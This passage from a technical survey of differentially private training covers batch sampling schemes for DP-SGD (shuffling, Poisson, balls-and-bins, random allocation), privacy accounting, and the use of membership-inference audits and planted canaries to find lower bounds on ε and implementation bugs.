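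Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the leakage by experiment. They ran a mechanism many times with either the target or a blank, counted how often an observer guessed wrong about which one had been used, and converted the error rates into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence. The observer used the likelihood ratio of P and Q, which is the best possible test.

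For one pass of 100 steps at σ = 1, they found ε ≥ 4.01, while the Poisson calculation gives 0.73. With enough runs, the audit matched Chua and colleagues' lower bounds but never exceeded them. This is some evidence that those bounds are close to the true values, at least for this test case.

They then took 101 combinations of noise, steps and passes from two published papers, one by De and colleagues on image classification and one by Li and colleagues on language models. De and colleagues say they shuffled and used the Poisson calculation. Li and colleagues don't mention shuffling, but their code uses a data loader that shuffles. Two-thirds of the combinations showed a substantial gap. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset at δ = 10⁻⁵, with the image datasets first.

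| Dataset | σ | Steps per pass | Passes | ε with Poisson | ε found by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results hardly change, because they used a lot of noise and very large batches. The language models were trained with less noise and many more steps per pass, and the worst of them had more than four times the stated ε. These figures come from running the simplified mechanism on the worst-case data at the published settings. They show the stated guarantees were wrong, but they don't measure what the trained models leak.

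For that, Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training. They trained a small network on 10,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers in batches of 100, with enough noise for ε = 1 under Poisson sampling. The result depended on how much of the training the observer controlled:

- An observer who chose every gradient reached ε ≥ 4.06.
- An observer who chose the target's gradient and one gradient in each of the other batches reached 3.46.
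- An observer who chose only the target's gradient stayed below 1, so the audit found no violation.

The opposing gradients in the other batches reveal the target's position. If those batches hold ordinary gradients instead, the observer must again look for one raised total in pure noise. Batch size also mattered. With batches of 1,000, the observer who chose one gradient per batch reached only 0.96. More runs might have shown a gap, but computing a million observations took up to 39 hours for each model setup.

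Many programs don't shuffle properly. When a dataset is too large for memory, data loaders often shuffle only within a small buffer. In an audit at a nominal ε of 0.2, the measured lower bound on ε was 0.31 with full shuffling and 1.12 with shuffling within blocks of 1,000 examples out of 10,000. Other programs cut the data into batches first and then shuffle the batches, so neighbouring examples stay together. An observer who controls the gradients can then mark the target's entire batch, and with this attack the audit found ε ≥ 1.86. Annamalai and colleagues found this order of operations in 290 public code files, about 2.6% of those they counted, though these files were for ordinary, non-private training.

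### Real Poisson batches at scale

The direct repair is to sample the way the proof assumes. Opacus offers this option, but it works well only when the program can quickly fetch any example. Chua and colleagues describe a version for very large datasets:

1. For each example, the program draws the list of batches that will contain it. It doesn't toss a coin for every batch. It draws the gaps between successive appearances from a geometric distribution, which gives the same result much faster.
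2. Many machines working in parallel group the examples by batch.
3. Every batch gets the same maximum size B. The program randomly drops examples from batches that are too large, and fills up small batches with dummy examples of weight zero.

Dropping examples from batches larger than B slightly changes the mechanism. If Ψ is the probability that one batch exceeds B, the total δ grows by at most T(1 + e^ε)Ψ. This increase can be negligible even when B is close to the average batch size. In the experiments, an average batch size of 1,024 needed a B of 1,328, and an average of 262,144 needed a B of 266,475, which is less than 2% larger.

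They tested it on 46 million online advertising records, using a network with 78 million parameters that predicts clicks. At the same σ, Poisson and shuffled batches gave about equally accurate models. When they added the extra noise that the lower bound requires to the shuffled runs, Poisson batches did better at small ε. Shuffled batches did slightly better at large ε, where Poisson sampling needs more noise.

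In non-private training, Poisson batches did worse than shuffled ones. Poisson sampling misses about 37% of the examples in one expected pass over the data, and still misses 0.7% after five passes. In private training, this made no visible difference.

### Placing each example independently

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, propose a scheme that is nearly as simple as shuffling. In each pass, the scheme independently assigns each example to one of T batches at random. Each example still appears exactly once per pass, but the batch sizes vary, and each batch on its own has the same distribution as a Poisson batch.

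Other examples now reveal nothing about the target's position. The worst case, which Chua and colleagues prove rather than conjecture, is

- with the target, P = the average over t of N(eₜ, σ²I);
- with the blank, Q = N(0, σ²I).

The weakest observer in the audit faced this same comparison and found no violation. Balls-and-bins sampling is always at least as private as shuffled batches or a fixed order. In the experiments, models trained with it were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling at the same σ, and its estimated ε was similar to or lower than that of Poisson sampling.

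The random check-ins once proposed for phones are essentially the same scheme. Their original analysis relied on the shuffling theorems, so it gave no better guarantee than shuffling.

Accounting is harder for shuffled batches than for Poisson sampling. If the target is in one batch, it can't be in another, so the steps aren't independent and an accountant can't simply combine them one by one. Chua and colleagues instead estimate δ by simulation, which is called Monte Carlo accounting. They draw many random outputs from P, compute the privacy loss c of each, and average max(0, 1 − e^(ε−c)), the hockey-stick weight from the section on later accountants. When δ is tiny, nearly all draws contribute nothing, so they use importance sampling, which draws the informative outputs more often and corrects for this in the average. They also use the sorted noise values to simulate long runs faster.

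### Why an equal number of uses helps

Random allocation, also called balanced iteration subsampling, independently assigns each example to exactly k of the T steps in a whole run, with every set of k steps equally likely. Balls-and-bins sampling is the case k = 1.

Dong and Özgür ask which scheme is best if examples choose their steps independently and each takes part k times on average. When the noise is very low, an observer can practically see which steps used the record. If it was used m times, in a pattern of steps that has probability p, the privacy loss is approximately

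m/(2σ²) + (√m/σ)·z + log p,

where z is a standard normal draw. As σ shrinks, the first term grows fastest. The average of m is fixed at k, so the way to avoid very large losses is to give every record exactly k uses.

Under Poisson sampling, the number of uses, m, varies. A record used five times on average in a long run has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of being used 17 times or more, so at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε has to cover 17 uses. For σ = 0.2, the first term is then 212, compared with 62 for five uses. The last term offsets part of this increase because patterns with more uses are less probable. Each extra use reduces log p by about log(T/k), or 4.6 for a record used in one step in a hundred. At σ = 0.5, an extra use adds only 2 to the first term, so the low-noise argument no longer applies directly. This helps explain why the savings are modest at practical noise levels.

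If each example is used a fixed number of times, more randomness in the timing helps privacy. Suppose each example is used k = 5 times in T = 100 steps. Random allocation has about 75 million equally likely patterns. Repeating balls-and-bins sampling for five passes, which uses each example once in every block of 20 steps, allows only 3.2 million, so an observer can infer more from the same evidence.

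With very high noise, the observer can't detect individual uses of a record, and the privacy loss depends mainly on the average rate at which each step uses it. This rate is k/T for both Poisson sampling and random allocation, so they become equally private. Dong and Özgür prove that random allocation is optimal in both limits, but not at the noise levels in between.

Shuffling uses every example exactly once per pass, which improves privacy, but its fixed batch size makes the examples' batch assignments depend on one another, which weakens privacy. This second effect is why the results on shuffled batches seem to contradict the previous result.

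| Batches | Uses of each example | Batch size | Other examples reveal the target's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Once per pass | Fixed | Yes |
| Poisson | Varies | Varies | No |
| Balls-and-bins | Once per pass | Varies | No |
| Random allocation | k in the whole run | Varies | No |

At small ε, the leak from fixed batch sizes dominates, so shuffled batches give weaker privacy than Poisson batches. At large enough ε the ranking reverses, and Chua and colleagues prove that Poisson sampling then gives weaker privacy than even a fixed order, because a record may land in several batches. Random allocation uses every record the same number of times but places each one independently of the others.

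### A Monte Carlo accountant for random allocation

To find the privacy loss of one simulated output y₁, …, y_T, an accountant has to compute a likelihood ratio. Each step t has a weight wₜ = exp((2yₜ − 1)/(2σ²)), and the ratio is the average, over every pattern of k steps, of the product of the k chosen weights. For T = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns.

Dong and Özgür avoid listing them. Let F(t, r) be the sum of these products over all ways to place r uses in steps t to T. Either step t is one of them or it isn't, so

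F(t, r) = F(t + 1, r) + wₜ · F(t + 1, r − 1).

Working backwards from the last step gives F(1, k), and dividing it by the number of patterns gives the likelihood ratio. In the example, this takes about 10,000 small calculations.

A quick test avoids most of the remaining work. The log of the likelihood ratio is at most k times the log of the average weight. If this bound is below ε, the output contributes nothing to δ, and the program can skip it. Only a fraction of outputs, on the order of δ, need the full calculation.

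Because an average of random draws is only an estimate, Dong and Özgür get a formal guarantee by using the simulation as a pass-or-fail check on a proposed σ and counting the small chance of a wrong pass as part of δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this takes on the order of a million draws. Finding σ for one setting took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on 16 to 32 processor cores, without GPUs.

They compared more than 60 settings, most of them from earlier papers. The table shows the noise each scheme needs in a few of these settings, with δ close to 10⁻⁵.

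| ε | Steps | Average uses per example | σ, Poisson | σ, random allocation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 9.6% |
| 8 | 391 | 10 | 0.691 | 0.639 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 781 | 10 | 0.855 | 0.822 | 3.9% |
| 1.26 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 3.3% |
| 1.26 | 10,000 | 100 | 3.12 | 3.12 | none |

The largest saving found was 9.6%, and the saving shrinks as ε per use gets smaller. The last row is the worked example from the 2016 paper, where the moments accountant needed σ = 4 for the same ε. In the worst case, the certified σ was 0.9% higher than for Poisson sampling, a difference Dong and Özgür attribute to the limited number of draws.

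Earlier accountants did not show this advantage. For the fourth row, a Rényi analysis of random allocation required σ = 2.09, far more than Poisson sampling needs. Dong and Özgür didn't train any models. They infer the accuracy benefit from earlier findings that the two schemes give equally accurate models at the same σ.

### How low the noise can go

These schemes change how much noise a given ε requires, but none works with almost no noise. Ertan and van Dijk's threshold for one pass of M steps is σ = 1/√(2 ln M), because the largest of M noise draws is typically about σ√(2 ln M). Below the threshold, that maximum is less than 1, the size of the record's contribution, so the batch containing the record tends to stand out. The result also applies to balls-and-bins sampling, since the observer has to distinguish the same two distributions.

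The proof assumes an observer who sees every noisy update and can subtract the contributions of all the other examples. Below the threshold, ε must be at least 0.96 for 1,000 steps by their formula, and this lower bound never rises above log 3 ≈ 1.1, however many steps are taken. The theorem therefore rules out an ε well below 1 at such low noise, but doesn't by itself rule out ε = 3 or ε = 8. Accountants give much larger values, and Ertan and van Dijk report ε far above 10 for realistic numbers of passes. The threshold for 100,000 steps is 0.21, well below VaultGemma's 0.614.

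*Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) gives a privacy guarantee for larger σ. It bounds how far the sum of the observer's false positive and false negative rates can fall below 1, its value for pure guessing, after one pass of balls-and-bins sampling. The theorem requires σ to be at least √(3/ln M), which is 0.66 for 1,000 steps. For σ between 0.27 and 0.66, neither formula settles the question, so an engineer has to use a numerical accountant.

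For σ = 1 and about 1.14 million steps, with 11.4 million examples in batches of ten, they prove that the sum is at least 0.99. Their numerical checks suggest that the true shortfall is close to

√((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(2π(M − 1))),

or about 0.0005 here, so the proved bound is some twenty times too cautious. Even the smaller number isn't a substitute for the usual guarantee. A shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to ε = 0 with δ = 0.01, and δ should be far smaller than that for 11.4 million examples. Over several passes, the proved shortfall grows in proportion to the number of passes. van Dijk and Ertan show that for very long passes it really grows only with the square root, as for Poisson sampling, but they have no explicit error bound for a run of a given length.

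Ertan and van Dijk stress that the noise threshold comes from the observer's powers, but it is difficult to prove a better guarantee for an observer who sees only the final model. Chua and colleagues cite a result that, under Poisson sampling and without extra assumptions about the loss function, the final model alone can leak as much as all the noisy updates.

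## Testing the guarantee with attacks

An accountant computes an upper limit on ε, which is correct only if the proof's assumptions hold and the code does what the proof describes. Attacks give a lower limit, because if an attacker can tell whether an example was in the training data more reliably than a given ε allows, the true ε must be larger. Researchers call such a test an audit, and the previous section described audits of shuffled batches.

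### From an attack to a lower bound

The auditor picks an example, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without it. An attacker examines each model and guesses whether the canary was in the training data. For instance, the attacker can guess "in" whenever the model's error on the canary is below some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the attacker guesses "in". The false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among models trained without it.

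By the limit on such tests that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved, TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, so

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Applying the same limit to the guess "out" gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and the auditor can use whichever bound is larger.

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 models whose proved ε was 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, using an ordinary image as the canary. The attack had a TPR of 0.017 and an FPR of 0.002, which for 1,000 models of each kind means 17 correct alarms and 2 false ones. These rates give ε ≈ ln(0.017/0.002) ≈ 2.1, but the number of false alarms could easily be so low by chance. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence intervals for proportions, gives a TPR of at least 0.0099 and an FPR of at most 0.0072, each with 97.5% confidence. Together, these bounds imply with 95% confidence that ε is at least ln(0.0099/0.0072)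 ≈ 0.32. Nasr and colleagues report 0.31.

The number of trials also caps the result. Even if the attacker made no mistakes in 1,000 trials of each kind, the true FPR could be as high as 0.0037, so the audit could not establish a lower bound on ε above 5.60. For n models of each kind, the cap is about ln(n/3.7). It is 4.0 for 200 models of each kind, and showing that ε ≥ 8 would take about 11,000 of each kind and a perfect attacker.

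### Observers with different powers

Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker more powers, one at a time. The table gives one result for each of five observers. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| What the observer sees | What the observer inserts | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model's error on the canary | An ordinary image (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 0.31 |
| Every intermediate model | One specially designed example (Purchase) | 2 | 0.25 |
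| Every intermediate model | A newly designed example at each step (Purchase) | 2 | 0.37 |
| Every intermediate model | A gradient | 1 | 0.3 |
| Every intermediate model | A gradient and the whole dataset | 4 | 3.6 |

A sixth observer, who inserted a designed example but saw only the final model, did almost as well as the observer who saw every intermediate model.

The strongest observer labels the training data with the untrained network's own predictions, so ordinary examples produce almost no gradient. They also set the step size to zero, which keeps the noise from changing the network and bringing those gradients back. This leaves little besides the inserted gradient and the noise. Nobody would train a model this way, but the guarantee has to hold for any data and settings. The result of 3.6 confirms that the proof is nearly exact for the observer it assumes.

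### Tighter audits on ordinary data

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the 2021 attack measured an ε below 1 when the proved ε was 8, even for an observer who saw every step and inserted gradients. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) raised the measured ε to 5.8 for the same kind of observer by changing the audit in two ways.

The first change uses the known shape of Gaussian noise. Suppose an attack on a Gaussian release flags 31% of members and 23% of non-members. Leaving sampling error aside, the general formula gives only ln(0.31/0.23) ≈ 0.3. For Gaussian noise, the same rates imply

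μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR) = 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24,

where μ is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This converts to ε ≈ 0.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The general formula can reach the true ε only through very rare outputs. In one test it needed 100 million observations to do so, compared with 1,000 for the Gaussian formula.

The second change treats every training step as a separate trial. At each step the auditor computes one noisy gradient sum with the canary and one without it, and measures the component of each in the canary's direction. After rescaling, the measurements follow N(1, σ²) with the canary and N(0, σ²) without it. Two training runs therefore provide thousands of observations, and a privacy accountant converts the measured privacy loss per step into an ε for the whole run.

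An observer who saw every step but could insert only images, not gradients, also came close to the proved ε when that was below 10, at least for one large network architecture. On a smaller network, the measured value fell far short of the proved one. An observer who saw only the final model did much worse. With 1,000 models of each kind and a proved ε of 8, the measured value was about 1.6 for the large network on CIFAR-10. It was significantly lower for the other networks and datasets, and on images of random pixels the attack detected no leakage.

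### Auditing in a single run

Even two runs are too many for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed how to audit a single run by planting many canaries at once:

1. For each of m canaries, toss a fair coin to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train one model and give each canary a score, such as the model's error on it.
3. Guess "in" for the canaries that look most like members and "out" for those that look least like members. Make no guess about the rest.
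4. Count the correct guesses.

The scores all come from the same model, so they aren't independent, but the analysis only needs the coin tosses to be independent, and they are. If δ = 0, the model can shift the odds for any one canary by a factor of at most e^ε, even for someone who knows all the other tosses. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and the number of correct guesses is stochastically no larger than a binomial count with that probability. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the success probability is at least 0.836 with 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164) ≈ 1.6. The full theorem also covers δ > 0.

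In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) reran this audit on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. They measured an ε of 0.55 when the proved ε was 1, and 3.57 when it was 8. A later version of the audit by Mahloujifar and colleagues, which uses the Gaussian trade-off, gave 0.70 and 5.18.

Andrew and colleagues adapted single-run auditing to federated learning, where the auditor plants clients instead of examples. Each planted client can send a random direction as its update. Because random directions in a large model are almost perpendicular, the auditor can look for each client separately. With a million parameters, a thousand other planted clients would together add only about 0.03 of an update's length along any one client's direction. An attacker could realistically insert gradients in this setting, because real participants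 send their own updates.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

The confidence intervals above are valid only if the auditor fixes the threshold, or the number of guesses, in advance. Many auditors instead tried every threshold on the same scores and reported the best result, which favours thresholds that did well by chance. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this was "technically not valid" but common.

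Dorseuil and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits of Gaussian noise with a known privacy parameter. With 10,000 scores of each kind, the reported lower bound on that parameter exceeded its true value in up to 19% of audits, although a 95% confidence level allows only 5%. An auditor can avoid this by using one part of the scores to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound, or by using a wider interval that holds for all thresholds at once. The table shows how such corrections change the results of earlier audits. Cebere and colleagues' observer sees the starting weights and the final model.

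| Audit | What the observer sees | Proved ε | Best threshold, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Every step | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, one run | Every step | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, one run | Every step | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Cebere and colleagues, inserted gradients | Final model | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, worst-case starting weights | Final model | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

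The correction matters more when the proved ε is 1. It lowers the 2023 audit's result from 0.54 to 0.04, which is almost uninformative. Part of each drop occurs because the corrections are stricter than necessary.

### A defence that lowers the measured ε

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (August 2026) proposed that algorithm designers target the measured ε as well as the proved one. Their defence removes the examples that a model is most likely to memorise. On the image datasets, it drops the five examples in each class whose gradients have the largest single coordinate after each pass over the data. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

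The filter doesn't change the proved ε. An example's score depends only on that example and the current private model, so it is the same in two neighbouring datasets, one of which has an extra example. If the extra example isn't among the top five in its class, the filter removes the same examples from both datasets. If it is, the filter removes it from the larger dataset and removes one more shared example from the smaller one. Either way, the datasets still differ by one example. The argument requires an algorithm that treats all orderings of the data alike, so it doesn't cover DP-FTRL.

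Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with each canary and 200 without it, at a proved ε of 10. The attacker saw only the final model.

| Data | Canary | Measured ε, DP-SGD | Measured ε, filtered | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blank image | 3.71 | 0 | 98.6%, 97.9% |
| MNIST | Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.6%, 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 71.4%, 70.6% |
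| CIFAR-10 | Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.8%, 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image built along the direction in which the data varies least | 2.93 | 0 | 71.0%, 70.9% |

On Purchase100, a version of the shopping data with 100 classes, the filter lowered accuracy at ε = 10 from 87.7% to 83.1%. In a few settings the measured ε rose slightly, which Modi and colleagues think may be due to chance.

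These figures use the best threshold without correction and assume a Gaussian trade-off. Modi and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail when training uses sampled batches or when the observer sees only the final model. They recalculated the results without the assumption, using half the models to choose the threshold. The undefended MNIST result then fell from 3.71 to 0.18, and the measured ε was zero in 21 of 25 undefended settings. With so few models, a zero is weak evidence of privacy, with or without the filter.

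An attacker who can insert gradients can use the filter to expose data. Modi and colleagues planted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second, raising the measured ε for the planted group from 4.4 to 27.3. This doesn't contradict the proved ε of 10, which applies to one example at a time. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with real inputs.

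The filter also removes members of small groups more often. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, it removed all the digits with an unusual colour when they made up 0.5% of each class. When they made up 25%, it removed about 4% of them and 1% of the others.

### A cautious proof or a weak attack?

When an attack measures an ε of 0.31 on a model with a proved ε of 4, the proof may be too pessimistic, or a better attack may have measured a higher ε. Which explanation people accept affects how they train models. Some researchers have argued that a language model trained with ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice, although such a guarantee is mathematically almost empty.

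The best evidence for the first reading comes from attacks that use only the final model of an ordinary training run. The ε measured this way stayed near 1.6 when the proved ε was 8, even with the improved statistics of 2023. Some theory also supports this reading, since researchers have proved a substantially stronger guarantee for convex models, a simpler class than neural networks, when the intermediate models stay secret.

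Low measurements of privacy loss have often risen when someone improved the attack. On CIFAR-10, better statistics and canaries raised the result for an observer who inserts gradients from below 1 to 5.8, without any change to DP-SGD. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit measured 8.06 against a guaranteed limit of 10, using only the final model, by choosing the starting weights. Better attacks have also exposed leaks in defences that have no proof, such as HAMP, which hides how confident a model is in its answers. An attack using only the predicted labels still detected 28.5% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Modi and colleagues' filter reduced the detection rate to 0.95%, but nobody knows how it will fare against attacks designed later.

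The measured and proved values nearly match for the observer that the proof assumes, so the first reading is wrong in that case. The real leakage may well be smaller for someone who sees only a normally trained final model, but a low measurement can't establish that, because it tests only one attack on one canary and the guarantee has to hold for every attack and every record. A company that wants to promise a smaller ε for this weaker observer needs a proof that the smaller value holds.

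### Bugs

Audits are more reliable when they look for mistakes, because a valid lower bound above the claimed ε is strong evidence that something is wrong. Tramèr and other researchers used such a bound to show that a published implementation of DP-SGD by Stevens and colleagues leaked far more than its stated ε allowed.

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tested their method on bugs that they had planted in code with a claimed ε of 1.27:

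- The code clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Every audit method they tried detected this, but only theirs showed that almost no privacy was left, with ε above 35.
- The random number generator could produce only 100 different noise vectors. Two of the older methods missed this. An official example for JAX, a machine learning library, once had a similar bug, reusing a random seed for different parts of the model.
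- The noise was slightly too small. Their audit detected the error when the true ε was 1.57, while the older methods missed it even at 2.17.

Clipping without noise gives no meaningful protection. Even with a small clipping bound, the measured ε was above 23.

An audit of single steps would probably miss a mistake in how the program samples its batches, because the accountant's calculation assumes the sampling is correct. If the auditor picks the best threshold without correcting for that choice, up to one in five audits of correct code can raise a false alarm. An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the code is correct, so Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, instead use protected hardware to generate the noise and spot-check the gradient computations.
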